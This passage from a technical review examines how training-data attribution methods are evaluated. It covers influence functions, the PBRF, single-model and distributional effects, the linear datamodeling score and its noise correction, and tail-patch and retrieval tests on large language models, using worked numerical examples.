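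The gaps also changed with training choices as expected. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

The comparison with cold-start retraining is a harsher test than ordinary leave-one-out. The retrained networks trained for one and a half times as many epochs as the original, so the measured changes include the effect of extra training, and they were not averaged over seeds. The value of 0.01 therefore does not show that influence functions fail to predict the expected leave-one-out effect.

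Bae and colleagues ran a further experiment that controlled for the extra training. They continued training one copy of the network on all the data, as a control, and another without the chosen example, then added the difference between their weights to the original weights. For MLPs on four datasets, the Spearman correlation with influence estimates was between −0.14 and 0.57 for ordinary warm-start retraining, and between 0.52 and 0.75 with the control copy. This supports their diagnosis better than the PBRF result does, because the comparison still involves training without the example.

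### Whether agreement with the PBRF validates an explanation

The derivation of the PBRF guarantees that a damped influence function is approximately a first-order estimate of the PBRF. High agreement between the two therefore shows that the linear approximation holds and that the program has solved its equations accurately. This helps someone developing a faster solver, who needs a well-defined correct answer to compare it with. It doesn't show whether the PBRF is what a user of the explanation wants to know.

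In the two-weight example, the second training example alone determined the second weight, so a user who asks where that weight came from would want the explanation to name that example. The PBRF assigns it no effect, because the trained model already fits it and nothing in the new objective moves the weights from their trained values. An influence function that also gives zero matches the PBRF exactly but fails to identify the example that determined the weight.

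Damping adds a second problem, since λ appears in both the formula and the target. If the four-number model has converged to 4 and λ is 10, removing the training number 10 moves the model by −0.140 under the PBRF, and the influence function predicts −0.136. The two agree more closely than without damping, but retraining would lower the mean by 2. Raising λ can therefore improve the score while making the target less relevant to retraining. Bae and colleagues found the same trade-off in their networks, where more damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap.

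They reply that the main uses of influence functions rarely depend on exact retraining. To support this, they gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked all the images by self-influence, the effect of removing an image on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking would find over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with about 20% if the same number of images were checked at random.

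The reply works for that task because the labels provide an independent measure of success. But the experiment compared the rankings only with random checking, and an image with a wrong label may stand out simply because the model fits it badly. Finding such images also gives little evidence of which training examples produced the model's answer to a particular query.

Many researchers have nevertheless adopted the new interpretation. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) accepts that influence functions are accurate when evaluated against the PBRF, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a classical way to avoid the original unrealistic assumptions. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) rely on it to choose examples for steering, which means changing a language model's activations to push its output towards a concept.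 They read a high score as a sign that emphasising an example would strengthen the concept with little effect on the model's other predictions. They can judge the chosen examples by how well the steering works, so they don't need to know what retraining would do, unlike someone who wants to find out whether an answer depended on a document's presence in the training data.

### The effect on one model with its randomness fixed

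A user may care about a particular trained model instead of the average over seeds. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom) defines single-model attribution for this purpose. It gives every training example a weight of 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. It fixes the initial model parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so the same training data always produce the same model.

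This changes how well a method can score. Let w be the list of example weights, f(w) the model's actual output on a query and p(w) the prediction. Over random seeds, the expected squared error is

average of (p(w) − f(w))² = (p(w) − average of f(w))² + variance of f(w).

The variance is training noise, which no attribution method can predict. With the randomness fixed, it is zero and a perfect prediction becomes possible.

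To test a method, a researcher drops some examples, reruns the original training with the same random choices, and compares the new output with the method's prediction. A dropped example gets weight zero in every batch that contained it, and the other examples keep their original positions. This requires the original data, code and random settings, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

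Ilyas and Engstrom's method, like that of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, differentiates through every training step to find how the output depends on each example's weight. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training and works backwards. At each step, it calculates how much each example in the batch contributed through that step, then adds up each example's contributions.

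When they dropped random sets of 1% of the images used to train a CIFAR-10 classifier, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions were also about the right size, whereas the earlier methods' predictions needed rescaling. Agreement fell when they dropped more of the data.

Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. This is modest for one query, but the total grows in proportion to the number of queries. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot account for the influence of data used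 in those steps.

Smoothness does not make the estimate correct for every deletion. In the two-weight example, weighting the second example slightly less only slows the second weight's approach to 3. After a long run, the gradient is therefore close to zero, even though deleting the example would leave the second weight at 0. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that such cases did not dominate there, but each test removed hundreds of images at once, so the effect of removing each image was not measured.

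Predicting how removing an example would affect a single model is useful for investigating why a deployed model gave a harmful answer. Averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds gives the expected effect, but nobody can recover the single-model effects from that average.

### The effect on the distribution of trained models

Someone choosing data for a future training run has no particular model to explain yet. For this case, Mlodozeniec and colleagues extend the expected leave-one-out effect to the whole distribution of outputs over random seeds. They define an example's distributional influence as a difference between the output distributions with and without that example. This difference can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. To compute this distance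 for two equally long lists of outputs, one can sort both lists, pair the outputs by rank, and take the square root of the average squared difference within pairs.

Suppose a classifier gives a photo a 0.4 probability of being a dog in half of its training runs and 0.6 in the other half. Removing one training image changes these values to 0.1 and 0.9. The mean is still 0.5, so the expected leave-one-out effect is zero. But the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.16, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.3.

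Deleting an example can also change every model without changing the distribution. If the deletion turned every 0.4 into 0.6 and every 0.6 into 0.4, each model's output would change by 0.2, but the distribution would stay the same and all three measures would be zero. A method could therefore predict distributional influence perfectly and still fail to explain any single model.

To predict the effect of removing a training example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full dataset and estimate how each model's weights would shift without the example. They can then compare the shifted models with many models retrained without it. In one experiment, they removed part of a dataset about concrete strength. The shifted models were closer to the retrained models than the original models were, in their means and in Wasserstein distance.

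Researchers used influence functions on MNIST to find training images whose removal would make an output vary less between training runs. Retraining without those images confirmed the predicted fall in variance. The images differed from those that most affected the output's mean. Someone who wants training to give repeatable results could use such predictions to decide which examples to leave out.

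Testing predictions about spread requires many runs. If outputs are roughly normally distributed, 50 runs give a variance estimate with a standard error of about 20%. Deleting one example from a large dataset usually changes the variance by much less, so these tests are more practical for groups of examples or small datasets.

### When the learner affects the data it sees next

The targets so far assume that removing one example leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards for its actions, and when developers train a language model on its own answers. In both cases, an early update changes how the system behaves, which affects the data it collects later.

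*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove an update in this setting. Replay repeats the rest of training on the data the system originally collected. The alternative, which Rege calls conditional intervention, keeps the history up to the update and lets the altered system collect new data afterwards. In both cases the original event stays in the history, but the system does not learn from it.

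The two can give opposite results even in a two-round bandit problem, in which a learner chooses between two slot machines. Suppose both machines always pay 1, and the learner initially chooses machine A with probability 0.25. It chooses A, receives 1, and updates that probability to 0.5. In the second round it chooses again and updates the probability again, with a larger step size.

In Rege's update rule, a payment raises the log-odds of the chosen machine, which are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other machine's. They rise by the step size times the payment, divided by the probability of choosing that machine. With a step size of 1.5 in the second round, the final probabilities of choosing A are as follows.

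| Machine chosen in round 2 | With the first update | Without the first update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.953 | 0.993 | +0.040 |
| B | 0.047 | 0.043 | −0.004 |

Replay keeps the original second choice, which had a 50% chance of being either machine, so removing the first update raises the final probability of A by 0.018 on average. If the altered learner makes its own second choice, it chooses A only 25% of the time. Its average final probability of choosing A is then 0.28, compared with 0.50 for the original learner, so removing the first update lowers the probability by 0.22. Replay leaves out the update's largest effect, which was to make the learner more likely to choose A again.

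Rege proves that such reversals exist for small changes in an update's weight. A further theorem shows that better replay data cannot always solve the problem. Knowing the replay result for every possible future, and how likely each future originally was, might not be enough to work out the effect of letting the learner collect new data, because that effect also depends on how the altered learner would change those probabilities.

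Researchers can estimate the effect from recorded data if the learner affects later data only through its choices and its probability of making each choice is known. They give more weight to recorded futures that the altered learner would have been more likely to produce than the original. This works only if every future the altered learner could produce was also possible for the original. Rege proves that the gap between the two targets shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided none of the learner's choices is close to certain.

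A direct test restores the learner and its environment to the moment of the update. The researcher then runs training forward many times with the update and many times without it, and compares the average outcomes with the prediction. This test would suit a developer who suspects that one early episode taught a model a habit that its later training data reinforced. For a large language model, every run would require generating new answers and repeating all the later training. A version that needs less computation accounts for the altered learner's effect on data collection for only a limited number of rounds.

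### Comparing the targets

A score is interpretable only if the tester states which of these definitions of removal it refers to.

| Target | What changes | What stays fixed | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected leave-one-out effect | The training set loses one example | The training procedure, averaged over seeds | The method predicts the average effect of training without the example |
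| Warm-start retraining | Training continues without the example | The trained weights as a starting point | The method predicts the result of further training, including the effect of training longer unless there is a control |
| PBRF | The loss on the example goes up | The other predictions and the weights, as far as possible | The program accurately computes a small local change to the finished model |
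| Single-model effect | The weight of one or more examples drops to zero | The initial weights, data order and all other random choices | The method predicts how this particular model would have differed |
| Distributional influence | The training set loses one or more examples | The training procedure, with seeds free to vary | The method predicts the change in the mean, spread or shape of the outputs over many runs |
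| Replay in adaptive learning | The learner skips one update | All the data, including data collected later | The method predicts the update's effect on later learning from the same data |
| Conditional intervention in adaptive learning | The learner skips one update and collects new data | The history up to that update and the rules of the environment | The method predicts the update's full effect, including its effect on later data |

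## Removing groups of training examples

Most of these targets are easier to measure when the tester removes many examples at once, partly because training is noisy. If the standard deviation between seeds is ten times the effect of deleting one example, detecting that effect takes about 800 pairs of training runs. If the effects add up, deleting 20 such examples produces a change of twice the standard deviation, so two pairs are enough.

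The other reason is that near-duplicates can mask each other's effects. Suppose the training data contain two copies of a news article, and a model needs to train on only one of them to be able to state a fact from it. Both leave-one-out effects are then zero, but deleting both copies removes the fact. If an answer instead depends on two different articles, deleting either one loses the answer, so adding their leave-one-out effects counts the same loss twice. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* traces the instability of attribution scores partly to the common assumption that an example's influence does not depend on the other examples.

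How much a copy matters therefore depends on how much of the other data is present. With c copies, deleting one matters only if all the others are already absent. If each of the others is present with probability t, the average effect is

(1 − t)^(c − 1).

With two copies, the expected effect of one copy is zero when all the data are present (t = 1) and 0.5 when half are. With ten copies, it is only 0.002 when half are present. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that several standard measures of an example's value can be read from the curve of this effect against t. The leave-one-out effect is the curve's value at t = 1, the Banzhaf value is its value at t = ½, and the Shapley value is its average over all t. The Shapley value divides the credit for the fact equally among ten copies, giving each 0.1.

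### Deleting the top-ranked examples

The simplest group test deletes the examples that an explanation ranks highest and retrains the model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, 2024) take 100 test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. For each input, they delete the k training examples with the largest positive scores, retrain with several seeds, and check whether the new models misclassify the input on average. Dembinsky and colleagues summarise a version by Guo and colleagues (2020) that instead measures the change in loss on the test input. Deleting helpful examples should raise the loss, and deleting misleading ones should lower it.

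Deleting any large group of training examples does some damage, so the result needs a control. Using the deletion of k random examples as the control can make a poor explanation look good. If an explanation lists 500 arbitrary dog photos as the causes of the answer "dog", deleting them leaves the classifier with fewer dog photos to learn from, and it may well do worse on the query than after losing 500 photos of all kinds. Deleting 500 random dog photos is a stricter control.

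A tester can also vary k and count how many examples must be removed before the prediction flips. Searching every possible group for the smallest one that flips it is infeasible, but any group that flips it gives an upper limit on the smallest group's size. If one method flips a prediction by deleting 30 examples and another needs 200, the first has found a more important group. The tester must compare the methods on the same queries, since a prediction that was already close to flipping will flip after a few deletions whichever method chose them. The query should also keep its label when the model is retrained with different seeds and nothing is deleted, or training noise could produce the flip.

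The count helps show whether a method finds duplicates. A method that correctly estimates leave-one-out effects gives both copies of the news article a score of zero and may leave them off its list. If a method lists both copies, deleting those two examples can remove the fact. However, the test reveals little about the rest of the ranking and doesn't measure whether the scores predict the size of the change.

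### Randomising labels

Deleting the named examples tests whether they are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, Krishnan and Wu (2017), in *PALM*, flipped a random 25% of the labels outside the named group and retrained. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the test differently, as flipping all the labels outside the group.

PALM uses a decision tree to split the training data into groups and fits a separate model to each group. It explains a prediction by identifying the group to which the query belongs. Krishnan and Wu applied it to a network that classifies film descriptions as horror or comedy, and to one that detects disallowed payments to medical researchers. They sampled ten mispredictions and ran 1,000 trials in which they corrupted labels and retrained. The prediction changed in about 25% of trials when the explanation was a random group, in at most 5% when it was the query's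 nearest neighbours or the nearest cluster of training examples, and in at most 1% when it was PALM's group.

PALM's group does seem to contain much of what determined these predictions. But in a two-class problem, flipping a quarter of the labels leaves three quarters correct, so a network could still learn most of the original pattern from examples the explanation left out. Group size also affects the result, because an explanation that names the whole dataset leaves nothing to corrupt and so passes perfectly. Krishnan and Wu gave the random and nearest-neighbour explanations as many examples as PALM's, which makes those two comparisons fair, but the cluster could be a different size.

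*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) corrupts the labels of the examples that an explanation ranks highest, for models that add up many small decision trees. With two classes, it flips each label. With more than two, it picks a new label at random, and for numerical labels it draws a random value between the smallest and largest in the data. This tests necessity, but corrupting an example differs from removing it. A dog photo labelled "cat" teaches the model something false, so it can do more damage than leaving the photo out.

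### The linear datamodeling score

All these tests choose the group from the explanation, so they examine only the examples at the top of the list. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random groups and tests all the scores together. It comes from work on datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set, without training anything. The linear kind gives each example a fixed contribution and adds them up:

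predicted output = constant + sum of the contributions of the examples present.

Researchers can estimate each example's contribution by training many models on random subsets of the training data and running a regression on the results. In 2023, Sung Min Park and colleagues published TRAK, which predicts model outputs on such subsets using far fewer trained models. TRAK compresses each example's gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, applies a version of the influence formula to the compressed gradients, and combines the results from several models. Park and colleagues also introduced the LDS in that paper to measure how well any method's scores work as a linear datamodel.

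To compute it for one query:

1. Use the attribution method to score every training example.
2. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, usually half the dataset.
3. Train R models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs on the query.
4. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M sums and the M average outputs.

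The published score is an average over many queries. Bae, Lin and colleagues use 100 subsets, 5 to 100 seeds per subset, and up to 2,000 queries. With five seeds, this takes 500 training runs, which can be reused for every query and method. LoRIF's leave-one-out test took 2,550 training runs of a small model to measure 50 deletions. The LDS takes fewer runs and involves every training example, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any single example.

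For this reason, a high LDS is weak evidence for an explanation that points to only a few examples. Suppose ten examples account for 5% of the variance in the retrained outputs, and a method wrongly gives all ten a score of zero but gets everything else right. Its predictions would still correlate with the outputs at about 0.97, the square root of 0.95. Deleting those ten examples and retraining would test more directly whether they mattered.

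### The score on four numbers

The model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates how the LDS works and where it can fall short. The query is again 5, and the influence scores are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and +1.5, where a positive score means that the number helps the model. These scores rank the four single deletions correctly. There are six ways to keep two of the four numbers, and each needs only one training run because training has no randomness. Rank 1 is the lowest loss.

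| Numbers kept | Summed score | Predicted rank | New mean | Actual loss | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | +1.25 | 1 | 6.5 | 1.125 | 3 |
| 2 and 10 | +1.00 | 2 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 10 | +0.75 | 3 | 5.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.75 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.00 | 5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.25 | 6 | 1.5 | 6.125 | 6 |

Two of the ranks are wrong by two places and the rest are right. The Spearman correlation is therefore 1 − 6 × (4 + 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.77.

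The scores fail because the effect of a number depends on which other numbers are in the dataset. In the full dataset the mean is 4, below the query, so the 1 increases the loss by pulling the mean further down. When the only other number is 10, the mean is above the query, so pulling it down reduces the loss. Deleting the 1 from the full dataset lowers the loss by 0.5, but deleting it from the pair 1 and 10 raises the loss from 0.125 to 12.5.

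Better estimates of the single effects would not help, because the exact leave-one-out effects rank the six pairs the same way as the influence scores and give the same 0.77. No fixed scores can rank all six pairs correctly. The 1 would need a higher score than the 2 to rank the pairs that include 10 correctly, but a lower score than the 2 to rank the pairs that include 3 correctly.

A less detailed set of scores does better. If the 1, 2 and 3 all receive −0.5, the predictions tie within each half of the table and the correlation rises to 0.88. This happens even though the new scores, unlike the original ones, don't show which of the three small numbers does the most harm in the full dataset.

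### How training noise lowers the score

Training noise also limits the LDS of a neural network. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate the size of this effect and show how to correct for it.

Each subset has an expected output, which is the average over all possible seeds. Let V be the variance of the expected output from one subset to another, and let W be the variance between seeds on the same subset. The noise ratio is r = W/V. Averaging over R seeds leaves noise with variance W/R, so the outputs that a tester actually compares have variance V + W/R. The noise is unrelated to the attribution scores and leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and one of them is now too large. Hence

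measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + r/R).

Even a method that predicts every expected output exactly cannot score above 1/√(1 + r/R). Training on more subsets does not raise this limit, because the extra outputs are just as noisy.

Vary and colleagues estimated r for three standard test cases: a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the language model BERT fine-tuned to decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and GPT-2 small fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2). The table shows the score of a perfect method on a query with the median noise ratio.

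| Test case | Median noise ratio | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

These are Pearson correlations. The LDS uses Spearman correlation, for which the CIFAR-10 limit with five seeds is about 0.75. The CIFAR-10 results are probably so much noisier because those models start from random weights, whereas BERT and GPT-2 start from the same pretrained weights in every run.

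Scores from different test cases are therefore hard to compare. A method that has an LDS of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on QNLI, both measured with five seeds, may still be more accurate on CIFAR-10. Comparing two methods on the same retrained models is safer, because noise reduces both methods' correlations on a given query by the same factor.

To correct for the noise, Vary and colleagues train at least two models on each subset. They estimate W from the differences between models trained on the same subset, then subtract W/R from the variance of the averaged outputs to estimate V, which they use to compute the correlation. The correction needs no training beyond the second seed. It also uses compute better than averaging over more seeds, which leaves fewer training runs for new subsets. According to their error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many training runs with plain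 averaging and four times as many with the correction.

Researchers can also calculate a score that includes the noise, to compare with earlier papers. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise-free score and the noise ratio from two seeds per subset, then calculate the score that averaging five seeds would have given. This was as accurate as actually averaging five seeds and took 2 to 5 times fewer training runs. The conversion to Spearman correlation assumes that scores and outputs are jointly normal. This is not exactly true for the two language models, but the resulting error stayed below 0.006 across 220 combinations of settings.

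Vary and colleagues also correct for a smaller error, noise in the attribution scores. The scores depend on which trained model the method examined, so many researchers average them over several models. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a large set of models to within 0.01 from only two of them.

The other error comes from using few subsets, which makes the Spearman correlation too low on average. If the true value is 0.5 and the data are normally distributed, four subsets give about 0.41 on average and 100 subsets give slightly over 0.495. Averaging over thousands of queries removes most of the random error but none of this bias. After correcting for it on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues needed 32 subsets to match the accuracy of the ordinary formula with 96.

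### Effects that do not add up

None of these corrections would change the 0.77 on the four numbers, where training has no noise and the table includes every pair. The shortfall comes from adding up fixed scores. Heidari and colleagues prove that any such sum gives an example the same effect regardless of which other data are present. The sum therefore cannot represent two copies of an example that can replace each other, or two facts that are useful only together.

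Their alternative, the tensor network datamodel, multiplies as well as adds. In its simplest form the prediction is a sum of products, and each product has one factor per group of training data, whose value depends on whether the group is present. Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 when the corresponding copy of the news article is present and 0 when it is not. Then

1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)

is 1 if the model saw at least one copy and 0 otherwise. With d groups and R products, the datamodel has 2dR numbers to fit, whereas a full table of outcomes would have 2^d entries.

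Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers on chains of three additions, such as 2 + 4 = 6, then 6 + 7 = 13, then 13 + 3 = 16. They could keep or remove each of 24 groups of training data, which gave roughly 17 million possible subsets. Each chain depended on two additions that these groups taught, with three interchangeable groups for each addition. They trained on 1,024 of the subsets, fitted several datamodels to the results, and used them to predict the results for new subsets. The linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.669, compared with 0.071 for the best tensor network.

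The researchers had designed this task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, on facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on new subsets and a single tensor network explained 67%. For a news classifier, the tensor network's estimates of each group's value were only slightly more accurate than the linear ones. Interactions clearly occur in ordinary fine-tuning, but a sum of fixed contributions can still account for much of the outcome. The linear datamodels and tensor networks in these comparisons were fitted to the same retraining results, so the experiments do not show how influence functions or TRAK would have done.

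The LDS can fail to reward a method for representing interactions correctly, because step 4 reduces every method to a sum. A tester can fix this by letting each method predict the output for each subset in its own way, then correlating those predictions with the retrained outputs. The ordinary LDS is fair for an explanation that consists of one score per example, because such a list encourages readers to add the scores up, and a low result may correctly indicate that the sum is misleading. A low result doesn't show whether the scores were wrong or the effects were never additive. Checking the same scores on smaller deletions can help to distinguish these cases, as it does for the four numbers.

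### Concepts that survive in every random half

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, object to using the LDS for image generators. They want to find the training images that taught a model a particular concept, such as a cartoon character, regardless of the style it is drawn in. In some datasets, a concept appears in over half the images, and a generator can learn it from a few of them. Removing half the data then hardly affects the concept, so the LDS understates the influence of the images that show it. The effect may appear suddenly, once nearly all of those images are gone.

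They incorrectly describe the usual LDS protocol as removing the most influential half of the data, when the subsets are in fact random. The objection applies to random halves too, even for rare concepts. If 20 images show a character, the chance that a random half omits all of them is about one in a million. If the generator needs only one of the 20 to learn the character, a practical number of subsets is very unlikely to produce a model that hasn't learned it.

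When several training examples teach a model the same thing, deleting the whole group that an explanation names is a better test than deleting one example, because the others can make up for a single loss. If an explanation lists the 20 images of a character, the tester can delete all of them and see whether the generator can still draw the character. For a concept that appears in half the dataset, the tester would have to keep deleting until few examples of it were left. Computing time is a harder obstacle to overcome. Park, Lai and colleagues estimate that training one text-to-image model to a barely usable standard takes about eight GPU-days, so training the 64 or more models of a typical LDS test would take over 500 GPU-days.

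They check whether the top-ranked images contain the concept, rather than retraining. In one experiment, they trained a generator on red and blue shapes but left out red triangles, then had it draw one. On average, 85% of the ten images their method ranked highest for a concept showed that concept, compared with 45% for TRAK. This tests whether a method can separate colour from shape, but it assumes that influential images resemble the output. Koh and Liang's fish classifier learned partly from photos of dogs, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. A program that picked out images showing the named concept would get a perfect score without measuring influence.

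Another of their experiments avoids the problem by planting a known cause. They kept a pretrained generator fixed and taught it a new word from a few example images, so those images alone determined what the word meant. They then searched for those examples among 100,000 other images. In a trial with 48 generated pictures, the top ten results contained 96% of the examples with their method and 4% with TRAK. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* favours a similar approach, which judges attribution methods by whether they detect training examples that an attacker has corrupted. In both cases the tester knows the answer without retraining. But a planted cause is much stronger than most natural ones, so a method that finds it could still miss influence spread over thousands of ordinary examples.

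### Settings and subset size

The LDS of a method also depends on settings that its users may not have examined. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied these settings for six methods in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, using 50 retrained models in each test. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Computing the attribution scores from a model at epoch 5 worked best for a small network on MNIST but badly for a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10. TRAK had seemed to get worse when it kept more of each gradient, which had puzzled its inventors. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that keeping more requires more damping, and that with suitable damping the extra detail improves the LDS.

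The retrained models in an LDS test, unlike the proximal Bregman response function, do not depend on the damping, so a method with a higher LDS really does predict them better. But if researchers tune their own method and run competing methods on default settings, the difference in LDS may come from the tuning.

Tuning every method equally takes little compute once the retrained models exist, since only the scores need recomputing. Vary and colleagues have published their models' outputs, with at least 20 runs for each of several hundred subsets, so others can do this tuning on their three test cases. The tester should tune on some queries and subsets and report results on others. People who want to explain their own model usually have no retrained copies to tune on. Wang, Deng and colleagues derive an indicator for choosing the damping without retraining, and it worked well across several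 datasets and methods.

The size of the subsets can matter even more. On the four numbers, the same influence scores have a Spearman correlation with the retrained results of 1 when three numbers remain, 0.77 when two remain and −0.2 when only one remains. In the last case, the scores rank the 10 first because it helps most in the full dataset, but training on the 10 alone gives the worst result of the four.

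No single deletion size is correct, because an example's effect changes with the amount of other data. A researcher deciding whether to discard the worst 1% of a dataset needs scores that predict the effect of deleting 1%, and a test on random halves could rank the methods in the wrong order for that purpose. However, noise is a larger problem with smaller deletions. If the effects are roughly additive, the variance between subsets is proportional to the fraction kept times the fraction removed, so it is about 25 times smaller for 1% deletions than for halves. A noise ratio of 3.43 would become about 87, and with five seeds a perfect method would score only 0.23.

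## Testing training-example explanations of large language models

Most of the tests described so far retrain the model, which limits them to small models. Such tests need hundreds or thousands of training runs, and the compute for each run grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By that rule, training the 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) once takes about 13 million times the compute of one run in the LoRIF leave-one-out experiment.

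Retraining is still practical for fine-tuning, the shorter training stage that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, removed the documents that their influence functions ranked highest, and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of random documents. This result supports the method, but it cannot confirm an explanation that points to documents from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Researchers test those explanations without repeating pretraining.

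### Extra training steps on the named examples

A tail-patch test trains the finished model a little more on the examples that an explanation names. Chang and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Rank the training passages by their influence on the query.
2. Load the final model, with the same training settings as in pretraining.
3. Take one training step on one of the ten highest-ranked passages.
4. Measure the change in the probability that the model gives to the query's answer.
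5. Go back to the final model, repeat for the other nine passages, and average the ten changes.

The perturbation is an addition, so the test measures what one more exposure to a passage would do now. With plain gradient descent and a step size η, a step on example z changes the query's loss by approximately

−η ∇ℓ(q, θ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The quantity this test measures has the form of the influence function without H⁻¹, the factor that accounts for how the other training data limit changes to the model's parameters. Methods that compare gradients therefore have a built-in advantage, because they estimate nearly the same quantity.

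A tail-patch test can pass a wrong explanation, because a training step on a text can raise the answer's probability even if the text wasn't in the original training data. For example, the model that learned the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 predicts 4. If the query is 5, one step of size 0.1 on the number 6 moves the prediction to 4.2 and lowers the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.32. The number 6 would therefore pass the test as influential, although the model never trained on it.

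The tail-patch test can also reject a correct explanation, because once a model has learned a fact thoroughly, another training step on the document it learned the fact from changes almost nothing. In the earlier example with two weights, the second training example would have a tail-patch score of zero, although it alone determined the second weight.

Li and colleagues used tail-patch tests to compare attribution methods on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. They took one training step on all the top-ranked examples together and tuned the learning rate by hand, so their scores are not comparable between models. On GPT-2 small, where they could also compute the LDS, the two measures rose together almost linearly. However, many of the points represent versions of similar gradient methods with different amounts of compression. Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal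 activations on two texts and uses no gradients, deviated most from the line.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) ran a more direct check, on only four queries, by retraining small models without the 20, 50 or 100 examples that each method ranked highest. Removing the examples picked by the paper's own method raised the loss more than removing those picked by BM25 or two other methods, which the paper cites as support for its tail-patch scores.

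### Looking for documents that state the fact

A retrieval test checks whether the named documents state the fact the model produced. It compares texts without changing the model or its training data. Chang and colleagues ran retrieval and tail-patch tests on the same rankings, using 5,415 facts such as the country where Carleton College is located.

The researchers' own influence method, TrackStar, compresses the gradients, corrects them for curvature and scales them all to the same length. They compared it with BM25 and Gecko. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Gecko is a model that represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. The methods first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, then all 365 million passages in the model's training data.

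Recall@10 is the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten results. The tail-patch score is the average change in the answer's probability.

| Method | Wikipedia sentences, recall@10 | Wikipedia sentences, tail-patch | Training data, recall@10 | Training data, tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.515 | +2.11% |
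| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding statements of the facts, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. Even training on sentences known to state the fact raised it less than training on TrackStar's passages did.

BM25's lead in retrieval doesn't necessarily count against the influence method, because a model may learn a fact from text that doesn't state it. One query asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia. TrackStar's top passage was about a different man, a professor named Alemayehu G. Mariam. The answer may have been based on the Ethiopian first name, in which case a passage linking such names to Ethiopia explains it better than an obituary the model never learned from. A retrieval test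 would count that passage as wrong. For facts that appear in 100 to 1,000 training passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top results stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it.

An explanation can also pass a retrieval test with no fidelity to the model. BM25 ignores the model, so it would return the same passages for a network with random weights. Gradient methods can also do well with little information about what a model has learned. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that attribution scores remained informative when computed from models that had never trained on the data in question.

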